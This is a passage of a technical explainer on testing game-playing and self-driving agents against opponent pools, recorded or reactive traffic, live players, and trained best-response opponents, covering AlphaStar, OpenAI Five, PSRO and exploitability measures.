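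An agent's ranking also depends on the conditions of play. The agent trained on one Pokémon team beat the agents trained on 3, 10 and 30 teams by 79–21, 83–17 and 92–8 when they played with that team, which all of them had practised with. It lost 33–67 to the 30-team agent when they played with four teams that none of the agents had trained with. A tester who reports a ranking therefore needs to state which opponents and starting conditions produced it.

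### Why a near-perfect opponent is not enough

Even an excellent opponent does not make the rest of the pool unnecessary, as the Leduc poker match between a near-equilibrium policy and a flawed learned agent shows. Timbers and colleagues had trained the flawed agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method. Its opponent came from CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. The A2C agent lost an average of 0.72 per game in either seat, but its NashConv was 4.78.

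NashConv covers both seats, so the figure to compare with the loss per game is half of it, an exploitability of 2.39. The near-equilibrium player therefore collected

$$\frac{0.72}{2.39}\approx 30\%$$

of the available winnings. A policy that chooses its actions completely at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play. In Liar's Dice, the near-equilibrium player won 87% of what was available against another A2C agent, so the shortfall varies with the game and the agent.

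An equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. It gains when the opponent makes a move that is bad against equilibrium play, but it does not change its strategy to exploit a particular opponent's habits. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that loses to the other three. The equilibrium is still to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. Now take an agent that plays the losing action 10% of the time, rock 60%, paper 20% and scissors 10%. The equilibrium player wins when the agent uses the losing action and breaks even on average against its other moves, however often it plays rock, for an average gain of 0.1. An opponent who always plays paper exploits the excess rock as well and gains 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.6.

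In a longer game, the same limitation affects which positions come up. An equilibrium player does not steer towards a position just because a particular agent plays it badly. If equilibrium play never reaches that position, no number of games against such an opponent will test it.

### Holding opponents out of training

An agent that trained against the members of a pool may have learned their individual habits, so testers should keep some opponents out of training. Lanctot and colleagues measured the difference with their 43 rock-paper-scissors programs. A learner that trained against all 43 won about 220 points per 1,000-throw match against them. When they trained the learner on 33 and tested it on the other 10, it won only 120 to 130 points per match, averaged over 50 different splits. Testing only on familiar opponents would have overstated its performance against new ones by roughly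 70% or more.

An easy way to get unfamiliar opponents is to repeat the same training with a different random seed. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) used this method in laser tag, a game in which two agents score by hitting each other with light beams. On one small map, agents scored 34% lower on average against opponents from other runs than against the ones they had trained with. On another map, they scored 72% lower. In a game of collecting apples, where the agents had little need to react to each other, the difference was only 0.3%.

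Both tests detect overfitting to particular opponents, but the held-out opponents come from the same source as the training opponents. Splitting 43 programs into training and held-out sets, for instance, does not test the agent against strategies that none of the programmers thought of.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to stop duplicates and weak opponents from distorting the ranking. The method defines a game in which two players each pick an agent from the pool, and each player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their pick beats the other's. The tester computes the Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a set of weights on the agents, then rates each agent by its average payoff against the pool, using those weights. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly, so that the answer is unique.

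In the example with two copies of C, the weights are a third each for A and B and a sixth for each copy. The copies share the weight that C had alone, and all the agents still tie at zero. For the three Pokémon agents in the cycle, the method gives about 43% of the weight to fictitious play, 13% to its version from imitation and 43% to double oracle, and all three tie again. That is a fairer description than a ranking with one of them on top, although it doesn't help a developer choose which to deploy.

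Nash averaging can also identify which members of a pool matter. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied it to 10 candidate evaluation teams in simulated football. It gave weight to only three, which formed a cycle that an ordinary rating would have hidden.

The weights depend on which agents are in the pool and can change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues give a three-agent example in which a very small change in the results moves all the weight onto one agent. Another agent's score then falls from 0 to −1.5, equivalent to an 18% chance of winning. When matches are noisy, a few games could cause such a change. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two further problems in the related case of rating agents on a set of tasks. The scores may depend on just a few tasks, and the evaluator cannot give important tasks more weight. The most important limitation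 for a worst-case test is that reweighting the pool cannot add a missing opponent.

### Growing the pool with best responses

Double oracle supplies missing opponents by adding a best response to the pool's current equilibrium in each round. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it runs as follows:

| Pool | Equilibrium within the pool | Best response from the full game | Exploitability of that equilibrium |
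|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | No action gains | 0 |

In the second row, paper is unbeaten in the pool but loses every game to scissors. The pool's results don't show this weakness because scissors is not in the pool. With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may first have to add every strategy in the game, as it does here.

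Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, extend the idea to games that are too large for exact calculation. Lanctot and colleagues start with a random policy, then repeatedly choose a mixture of the policies in the pool, train a new policy against that mixture by reinforcement learning, and simulate games to fill in the new row and column of the payoff table. The mixture need not be an equilibrium. They warn that responses to equilibrium mixtures may not generalize to parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches, so they give every policy in the pool at least a small probability.

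In Leduc poker, PSRO did better than NFSP, a deep learning version of fictitious play, against a fixed set of opponents made up of a random player and two players derived from CFR. But NFSP eventually reached a lower exploitability. Testing only against the fixed set would therefore have favored PSRO, even though NFSP did better in the worst case.

How well a growing pool covers the game depends on which responses enter it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, measure coverage by population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the pool's policies can achieve. They prove that for every rule that chooses the mixture using only results within the pool, and for every number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies in which the method either never reaches equilibrium or does so only after adding all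 of them. In some of these games, a rule with access to the full payoff table would need only a few additions.

Their own method trains several candidate policies in each round and estimates the population exploitability that would remain after adding each one. It then adds the best candidate, along with the response that exposed the enlarged pool's remaining weakness. The method reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO for the same amount of play. However, the estimates come from trained opponents, so if those opponents miss a weakness, the pool will look more complete than it is.

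### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large pool belongs to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained twelve agents at once for 44 days and regularly saved frozen copies, which produced a league of almost 900 players. The twelve had different jobs:

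- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, were the ones meant for use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against the whole league and 15% against past exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. The system saved a copy when an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, then reset the exploiter to a network trained on human games.
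- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

Main agents played difficult opponents in the league more often than easy ones. If a main agent beats an opponent with probability $x$, the chance of drawing that opponent is proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $p$ sets the strength of the preference. With $p=2$, an opponent the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This keeps hundreds of easy opponents from crowding out a rare but effective counter-strategy.

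In a smaller version of the experiment, the main agents' Elo rose from 1540 without exploiters to 1824 with both types. Elo barely differed between plain self-play (1519) and self-play mixed with games against past versions (1540), even though plain self-play led to more forgetting. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixed method. The team also kept some opponents that each followed a particular human strategy out of training, and the main agents improved against these as well.

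League training still left AlphaStar with weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues report that strong human players easily beat AlphaStar in the replays DeepMind released, using uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with gun towers. They rebuilt AlphaStar's method on a smaller scale and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. An exploiter that starts from human play and explores freely has more difficulty beating the main agent as that agent improves, so a lack of successful exploits late in training may mean only that the search has become too weak.

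Their alternative assigned each exploiter a specific strategy from human games, choosing some that the main agent played well and others that it had barely practised. It also trained agents to predict the opponent's hidden plans. After ten days of training, they tested the main agents of both systems against every saved player in the two leagues:

| Main agent | Average win rate | Win rate against its worst opponent |
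|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| Huang and colleagues' system | 84.1% | 44% |

The 1% shows how misleading an average can be in a pool of this kind, since the agent won 70% of its games overall but lost nearly all its games against one opponent. The figure does not measure the original AlphaStar, which trained for longer and with more computing power.

### When the pool stops growing

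Researchers usually stop adding opponents to a pool because they run out of compute, so the stopping point is weak evidence about which strategies remain undiscovered. They could prove the pool complete only by computing an exact best response to it and finding that this response gains nothing.

The final agent may also differ from anything the exploiters faced, because they trained against earlier versions and every later update can introduce a new weakness. In PSRO, as in fictitious play, the responses are trained against a mixture of policies, so a developer who deploys only one policy from the mixture has a more predictable agent than the one used in training.

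The rock-paper-scissors collection gives a rough idea of how much a finished pool can miss. Lanctot and colleagues froze each of the 43 programs, trained eight learners against it, and kept the best result. On average, a program lost 316 points a match to its toughest opponent in the pool and 420 to the best learner, so the pool revealed about 75% of the loss that training revealed. For most programs the share was between 50% and 100%. The pool missed the remaining quarter of the known loss even though its programs came from many different programmers and the game has only three actions per throw.

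## Testing against recorded human behaviour and human players

A pool of programs contains only the behaviour that its programmers and training runs produced, but an agent that will work among people also has to cope with human behaviour. Testers can supply that behaviour in three ways. They can replay recordings, in which people do the same thing whatever the agent does. They can train a model to imitate the recordings, so that the simulated people respond to the agent. Or they can use live players, who respond to the agent and also learn from one game to the next. A claim that an agent did well "among humans" can refer to any of these tests, which support very different conclusions.

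Driving is the clearest case because developers have large collections of recorded traffic and routinely use them to test new planners in simulation. A planner is the part of a driving system that decides where the car goes next.

### How log replay works

A recording, or log, comes from a car with sensors that drove through ordinary traffic. It gives the position, heading and speed of the car and of the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around it, typically ten times a second. *NuPlan* (2021) and *Waymax* (2023) introduced two widely used simulators that run on such logs. In a replay test, the steps are:

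1. The simulator loads a short scene, usually 8 to 14 seconds long, and places every road user where the log has it at the start.
2. The planner receives the scene and a route or goal, and chooses what the tested car should do.
3. The simulator moves the tested car accordingly for a tenth of a second.
4. It moves everyone else to their next recorded position.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the scene ends, and the simulator then scores collisions, progress and other aspects of the drive.

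This is a closed-loop test, meaning the planner's choices determine what it faces next. In an open-loop test, the tested car follows the log too, and the tester only compares the planner's intended path with the human driver's. The score therefore measures similarity to a person, and the test involves no interaction.

Closed-loop replay is realistic as long as the planner drives much as the human did. When the planner drives differently, the surrounding cars still respond to what the human did. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan, notes that the simulation then diverges quickly from the log.

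### False collisions and false passes

Suppose the recorded driver kept a steady 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The planner under test takes that driver's place and slows to 10 metres per second as a precaution near a crossing. The car behind replays its recorded motion, so it closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the tested car after four seconds. This collision is false because any attentive driver would have braked.

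A false pass is harder to notice. If an oncoming driver in the log slowed down to let the recorded car turn left, the replayed driver slows down at the same moment for every planner, so a planner that turns without checking for oncoming traffic passes the test. If the planner cuts in just ahead of a replayed car, that car never brakes hard or swerves into a third car, so the simulator records no crash.

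*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with four planners that drive from camera or laser-scanner data. In each of 656 pairs of episodes, one episode used replayed vehicles and the other used vehicles that followed their recorded paths but braked when something blocked them. A collision counted as the tested car's fault unless that car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

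| Episodes with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car not at fault | 195 (30%) | 9 (1%) |
| Tested car at fault | 113 (17%) | 139 (21%) |

Almost all the collisions in the first row disappeared once the other cars could brake. Under replay, 98% of them were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car.

The evidence for false passes is weaker. According to the abstract, replay under-counts collisions caused by the tested car. The change in the second row is in that direction, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 10. A rise could also occur because removing a false collision that would have ended an episode early gives the planner more time to make a mistake of its own. The simulated camera images add uncertainty too, since they become less accurate as the car leaves the recorded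 path. In reactive traffic, only 64% of the at-fault collisions happened where Li and colleagues considered the images reliable.

Other comparisons have given conflicting results on whether reactive traffic makes a test easier. In *Apollo World* (2026), it raised the share of ordinary scenes that passed the collision check from 92.3% to 98.9%. In *REINS* (2026), which tested planners on recorded highway traffic, collision rates rose when nearby cars reacted, from 6.1% to 6.9% for one planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for another. A tester therefore cannot correct a replay score by subtracting a standard number of false collisions. The tester can learn much more by running the same scenes in both replayed and reactive traffic and sorting the collisions by fault.

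### Traffic that reacts

The usual reactive car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula for acceleration:

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ the target gap and $a$ the car's maximum acceleration. At two thirds of its target speed and with twice the target gap, the car accelerates at about 0.55$a$. At the same speed with half the target gap, it brakes at about 3.2$a$.

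The formula depends only on the vehicle ahead, and the nuPlan cars that use it stay on the centre line of their lane. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that these cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, and that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and distort rankings. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react at all, because nuPlan replays them from the log even in its reactive mode. Its developers considered their behaviour too hard to model.

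IDM traffic can also penalize good driving. *CaRL* (2025) includes a test in which the tested car repeats the human driver's recorded path. On nuPlan's scale of 0 to 100, the car scores 93.5 among replayed cars but 80.3 among IDM cars. The score drops even though the path is the same, because the IDM cars move away from their recorded positions and the tested car cannot adjust to them.

Imitation models are meant to solve both problems. Developers train a network on logs to predict how each road user will move next, then run it step by step so that its predictions take the tested car's latest movements into account. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with a model of this kind. It controls the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, and the rest still follow the log. These are some of the scores on a set of difficult scenes:

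| What controls the tested car | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, an imitation planner | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner, another imitation planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |

PDM-Closed scored more than six points higher than both imitation planners in IDM traffic, but at least six points lower in learned traffic. On a random set of scenes, it stayed ahead in both kinds of traffic. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners may have benefited from the older benchmark's simplified traffic. That is plausible, but the new benchmark may also be biased. Its traffic and the imitation planners learned from similar human data, so they may make similar predictions about each other's behaviour and have the same gaps.

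A model can also resemble human traffic closely and still react badly to the tested car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compared traffic models in scenes where that car does something different from the log. All the learned models had far fewer collisions with it than replayed traffic did, but the most realistic were not always the safest. For example, MTR matched the logs less closely than CTG but had fewer collisions. The log records only how traffic responded to one history, so a planner that behaves unusually puts the traffic model off-distribution as well. If the tested car then collides with a simulated one, the tester has to work out whether the planner or the traffic model failed.

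Some newer simulators let the tester choose how aggressive the traffic is. On a set of dense scenes in *Apollo World*, the tested car collided in 2.1% of cases with the most cautious traffic, 3.8% with the default setting and 15.6% with the most aggressive traffic. A collision rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the traffic setting. Aggressive traffic is a harder test, but it tests every planner in the same general way, whereas an opponent trained against one victim can learn that victim's particular mistakes.

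### What human records leave out

Rare behaviour is missing from most logs because the logs are short. The training part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which supplies Waymax's scenes, has about 500,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or 52 days of driving by the recording cars. If the scenes were a random sample of driving, an event that a car encounters once in 10,000 hours would have only about a 12% chance of appearing in them. Replaying the scenes does not add new events. An agent that completes 1,000 independent scenes without failing could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%.

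Players in competitive games rarely try tactics they expect to lose with, such as an odd opening, so records of human play contain little evidence about how an agent would respond to them. An agent may still lose to an uncommon tactic, as AlphaStar did in StarCraft II.

Selecting records for quality removes still more behaviour from the data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model only on the recording car's own path in each scene, since it is "typically the highest-quality trajectory". This suits a model meant to teach good driving, but as a test opponent it would under-represent the distracted and impatient drivers whom the tested car most needs to handle. Similarly, a collection of games between experts lacks the moves beginners would make.

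Logs also contain no reactions to the tested agent, because it was not on the road when they were recorded. Pedestrians may learn to step out in front of a car that always stops for them, and other drivers may learn to cut in front of one that leaves a large gap in heavy traffic. More recordings of people interacting only with each other would not reveal either habit.

### Why testers still need human data

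Self-play and trained opponents cannot replace human data in testing driving policies, because driving is not a zero-sum game and the minimax guarantee does not apply. Two drivers both do well if they both keep left or both keep right. A policy that learned to keep left would never collide with a copy of itself on a two-way road, but it would drive into oncoming traffic in a country where people keep right.

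Cornelisse and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. They trained one policy by self-play alone, with a reward for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. They trained a second with the same reward plus a penalty for departing from an imitation model built on 30 minutes of human driving. In tests on 10,000 new scenes, the first policy had a collision rate of 1.0% when driving among copies of itself, and the second had a rate of 0.2%. Among replayed recordings of human drivers, both completed about 97% of their drives without a collision or leaving the road. The first policy caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes and the second in 0.7%, but the second left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes against 0.6%.

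The overall score among replayed humans did not show this difference, because the second policy lost about as much by leaving the road as it gained from fewer collisions. The comparison is also a good way to use replay despite its faults, because both policies faced the same recorded drivers and the team counted only collisions that the tested car had caused, which removes many of the false ones. The team used IDM traffic as a third test, since each kind of traffic can expose a different failure.

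Human data also helps a tester decide which failures deserve attention. An unrestricted opponent can make almost any car crash by driving straight at it. A tester who knows how people drive can separate a planner's mistakes from crashes that no driver could avoid.

### A self-play driver on human benchmarks

The strongest evidence that an agent can do well on these tests without human data comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained a driving policy in it for 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The run took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

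Up to 150 road users shared each simulated world, and one network controlled all of them, from trucks to pedestrians. Each received its own randomly chosen goals and reward weights, which the others could not see. A road user with a low penalty for running red lights tended to run them, and a few would drive against traffic. The network therefore had to cope with a wide range of driving styles, even though every driver was a copy of itself. Training also discarded about 80% of the experience, keeping the moments when an action was clearly better or worse than expected. Otherwise, uneventful driving would have dominated the data.

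The team then tested the policy on three benchmarks without any further training:

- On nuPlan it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner.
- On three sets of routes in CARLA, a simulator with hand-designed hazards, it scored between 92 and 99. The best earlier program scored between 83 and 92 in the same setup.
- In Waymax it had a collision in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a planner trained by imitation.

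The team reviewed every collision in the two benchmarks based on logs. Of the 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes, nine came from sensor noise or impossible starting positions, four from replayed pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles running red lights. Of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others involved IDM cars that behaved absurdly, such as by swerving into the tested car, or scenes that began with a collision already under way.

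These results show that self-play can produce a driver that copes with unfamiliar roads and several kinds of traffic. However, the abstract's statement that the policy excelled "amidst human drivers" needs qualifying, because no person reacted to the policy. The maps and starting positions came from real driving, and Waymax's cars followed recorded paths, but IDM controlled the speed of the other cars in both log-based benchmarks. Each log-based scene covered less than 100 metres, which left no time for another driver to learn the policy's habits. None of the benchmarks included an opponent trained to make the policy fail.

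In a separate test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, but every other driver was again a copy of it. The team had also set all the copies to drive cautiously and removed the random disturbances used in training. The figure measures how safely these cautious copies drive together and is not comparable with human accident statistics.

A later attempt to build on Gigaflow shows what such a figure can miss. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts in which a car on a side road was supposed to give way to a car on the main road. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of cases, the car on the main road gave way instead. When the team hid the line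 that marks who must give way, the outcome changed in only one case.

The copies had found a workable way to avoid each other, but it ignored the actual rule, and a human on the main road would expect to go first. In CARLA, where the policy met other kinds of drivers, it sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and then neither car moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of others. Their result shows that a policy can have a perfect safety record among copies of itself and still have a habit that would be dangerous among people. It does not show that the original Gigaflow policy has the same flaw, since that policy was larger, had far more training and scored much better on the same benchmarks.

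### Live players who can adapt

The largest public test against live players involved OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

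Two games are far too few to reveal a rare weakness, and OG had little chance to learn from the first before playing the second. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier program for one-on-one games. It opened OpenAI Five to the public from April 18 to 21 to find out whether such strategies could beat it too.

The program won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. That rate slightly overstates its performance, because 3,140 of the wins were games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before the main part of the game had begun. Excluding those games, it lost 42 of 4,117, or about 1%.

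The losses were not spread evenly. According to ONE Esports, one team won ten games in a row by consistently split-pushing, a strategy in which players attack different parts of the map at once instead of meeting the enemy in a single large fight. The team had almost certainly found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. If the agents had an independent 1% chance of losing each game, the probability of losing a given ten in a row would be $10^{-20}$. General skill is not a convincing explanation either, since the world champions had lost both of their games.

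GamesBeat reported that three other teams won three games in a row and four won two. Those counts allow at most 23 winning teams, but Berner and colleagues counted 29, so the exact number of repeat winners is uncertain. The ten-game streak accounts for almost a quarter of all the losses.

The 99.4% average estimates how well the program does against whoever chooses to play it, while the streak shows how it does against an opponent who has learned what works. Once the strategy is public, other teams can copy it, which would lower the average even if the program stayed the same. Log replay could not have revealed this, because a recorded player never tries the winning strategy a second time.

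Even so, the event was a short search for weaknesses. Teams played an average of 2.3 games each, and most probably cared more about winning or enjoying themselves than about finding the program's flaws. The public games totalled 10.7 years of playing time, which GamesBeat compared to roughly 12 minutes of the program's self-play training. A learning program can search for much longer. In Go, a trained opponent found the winning attack, and human experts then learned to repeat it.

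## Training an opponent against the fixed agent

A learning program can play millions of games against the same agent, with a reward that depends only on beating it. To test an agent this way, the tester should:

1. Freeze the victim. This means fixing its weights, its number of visits and every other setting that affects its moves. A Go program that makes 800 visits per move is a different victim from the same network with one visit.
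2. Decide what the opponent may observe, which actions it may take and how much it may know about the victim.
3. Choose the opponent's objective, which in a zero-sum game is normally its own score.
4. Choose its starting weights and its compute budget. The weights can be random, copied from the victim or taken from a network that imitates people.
5. Train several runs with different random seeds, in each seat of the game.
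6. Play the finished opponents against the victim in new games, and report the best result as a lower bound on exploitability, along with the budget.

### Why freezing the agent simplifies the problem

In self-play both sides keep changing, so a move that worked early in training may stop working later. Once the victim is frozen, its choices are just another source of randomness in the environment. Suppose that in state $s$ the opponent chooses action $a$ and the victim chooses action $b$ with probability $\pi(b\mid s)$. For the opponent, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

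$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

The victim's policy and the rules of the game stay fixed during training, so ordinary single-agent methods apply, and the optimal policy is exactly a best response to the victim. This policy can be deterministic because the victim cannot adapt to a predictable opponent. If the game has hidden information, the opponent sees only part of $s$. Yu and colleagues note that the game is then a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a single-agent problem with a hidden state.

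A poker game with a single bet shows how this works. Each player puts one chip in the pot. The victim receives an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the opponent always has a king. The victim can check, in which case the higher card wins, or bet a second chip, in which case the opponent must call or fold. Suppose the victim always bets with the ace and bets with the queen 10% of the time. When the opponent sees a bet, the probability of an ace is

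$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}=\frac{10}{11}.$$

Calling a bet loses two chips against the ace and wins two against the queen, an average of −1.64 chips. Folding loses only one chip, so the best response is to fold to every bet. The victim bets in 55% of hands and checks with a queen in the other 45%, so the opponent averages 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 chips per hand.

The opponent still loses on average, but it is exploiting the victim. In equilibrium, the victim would bluff with a third of its queens and the opponent would average −0.33 chips per hand, so the best response gains 0.23 chips per hand over the value of the game. Adding up the results from both seats, as NashConv does, avoids the need to know that value.

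### What the opponent may know and do

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows about the victim and what the attacker can do. In a test that measures exploitability, the attacker must play legal moves and observe only what a player in its position could observe. It may know the victim's full policy, because a best response is by definition chosen with that knowledge.

Letting the opponent see the victim's cards would inflate the measured gain. In the example above, such an opponent would fold to the ace and call the occasional bluff, averaging +0.05 chips per hand. The apparent gain over the value would rise from 0.23 to 0.38, which no legal player could achieve.

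Limiting the opponent does not invalidate the lower bound on how much the agent can lose. A poker opponent restricted to a few bet sizes may win less than it otherwise could, but the best possible opponent would win at least as much. A tester may also limit the opponent to what a realistic attacker could do, such as playing 10,000 games without access to the agent's weights. If this opponent finds no exploit, that is some evidence that such an attacker would also fail, but very little evidence about the best possible attacker.

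*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studied a much more powerful attacker, one that deletes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. The deletions could represent a broken motor or a platform that withdraws a feature. In Leduc poker, the victim averaged −2.30 per hand when the attacker could use the victim's private card to decide what to delete, −1.71 when it could use only public information, and −0.98 when deletions were random. The measured damage depends heavily on the attacker's access, so a result means little without the threat model. These figures do not estimate exploitability, because no legal opponent can delete moves and Kujur's victims kept learning during the attack.

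### Computing the best response exactly

In a small enough game, the tester can calculate the best response without any training, working backwards from the opponent's last decisions. For each situation the opponent can distinguish, the tester averages each action's payoff over the possible hidden states, weighted by how likely chance and the victim's policy are to produce them, and picks the action with the highest average. The poker example showed this calculation for a single decision.

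The difficulty is the number of hidden states. Rudolph and colleagues give these sizes for their five games:

| Game | Game states | Situations the players can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million |

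The team reduced the running time to between 30 and 90 seconds, mainly by avoiding the full game tree. Their code uses the sequence form, which describes a player's policy by the probability of choosing each possible sequence of that player's own actions. If the vectors $x$ and $y$ hold the two players' probabilities, the average payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$, where $A$ holds the payoffs for pairs of sequences. The matrix $A$ is too large to store easily, so the code generates its entries as needed.

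The remaining savings depend on the game. For games on 3×3 boards, the code divides the 81 possible two-move openings among several processor threads. In Liar's Dice, every bid is public and the players roll their dice independently at the start, so the code can compute the payoffs at each public state in time proportional to the number of possible hands, without comparing every pair of hands.

Faster code cannot extend this exact calculation to the largest games. In 2011, researchers did it for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. According to Timbers and colleagues, the no-limit version has around $10^{160}$, and Go is even larger. A computer that handled 29 billion states every 90 seconds would need more than $10^{151}$ seconds for no-limit hold'em.

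### Local best response

Poker researchers needed a substitute for the exact calculation, and in 2016 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response. It does no learning. At each decision, it:

1. uses the victim's policy and the betting so far to calculate the probability of every hand the victim might hold;
2. estimates the value of each available action by assuming that both players will only check or call for the rest of the hand;
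3. takes the action with the highest estimate.

The assumption in step 2 is usually wrong, because real players go on to bet and fold. The result is still a lower bound, since local best response is a strategy someone could play, and the true best response wins at least as much.

The main weakness of this method is that the result depends on details of the set-up. Poker results are usually given in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, or mbb/h. Timbers and colleagues cite a case in which the measured result against one fixed policy ranged from a loss of 867 mbb/h to a win of 46 mbb/h, depending only on which bet sizes the method could use.

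The method remains in use because it takes little computation. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions* (2026) gives the trained opponent four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot and bet everything. Each test of a saved poker agent took roughly 12 hours of processor time, compared with 120 hours for matches against Slumbot, an established poker program.

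### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the check-and-call assumption with a neural network that learns the value of each situation against the particular victim. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, uses the network to guide a tree search, as AlphaZero does, with two changes. At the start of each simulated line of play, it draws a hand for the victim from the exact probabilities, as local best response does. It then takes the victim's moves in that line from the victim's policy. If the tester can see only the victim's moves, a second network can learn to imitate the victim for use in the search. The search will be less accurate, but any score the finished opponent achieves against the real victim is still valid.

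The team first tested the method on victims whose exploitability they could calculate. In three small versions of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, and four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard, they stopped CFR+ after ten iterations so that its policies still had flaws. ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the true NashConv.

They also compared it with local best response on very simple players of limit hold'em. The figures are NashConv in mbb/h:

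| Victim | Local best response | ISMCTS-BR | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always calls | 2,310 | 2,270 | 2,330 |
| Plays at random | 5,690 | 7,960 | 8,800 |

Local best response did slightly better than ISMCTS-BR against the player that always calls, because its assumption describes that player perfectly. Against random play, which includes a lot of folding, it missed 35% of the exact figure, while ISMCTS-BR missed 10%. The ISMCTS-BR result also depends on the version of the method. For the player that always calls, the 2020 version of the paper reported 69% of the exact figure, while the final 2022 version, used in the table above, reported 97%, even though that player was equally exploitable in both.

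The order reversed against Slumbot. Although Slumbot does well in ordinary matches, a reproduction of its 2016 version lost 1,259 mbb/h to ISMCTS-BR. It would have lost only 750, the average of the two forced bets, by folding every hand. Local best response had previously won 522 or 763 from the original program, depending on the available bet sizes. When the researchers made local best response check or call through the first two rounds of betting, it won 4,020 or 3,763.

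An exact best response could not gain from such a restriction, because it could check and call anyway. Local best response probably gained because its estimates are least reliable early in a hand, when most of the betting is still to come. If the reproduction plays like the original, ISMCTS-BR found less than a third of the known weakness despite using far more computing power (around 130 specialised chips per experiment). Since each of these results is a lower bound, a tester who has several should report the highest.

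### What a failed search means

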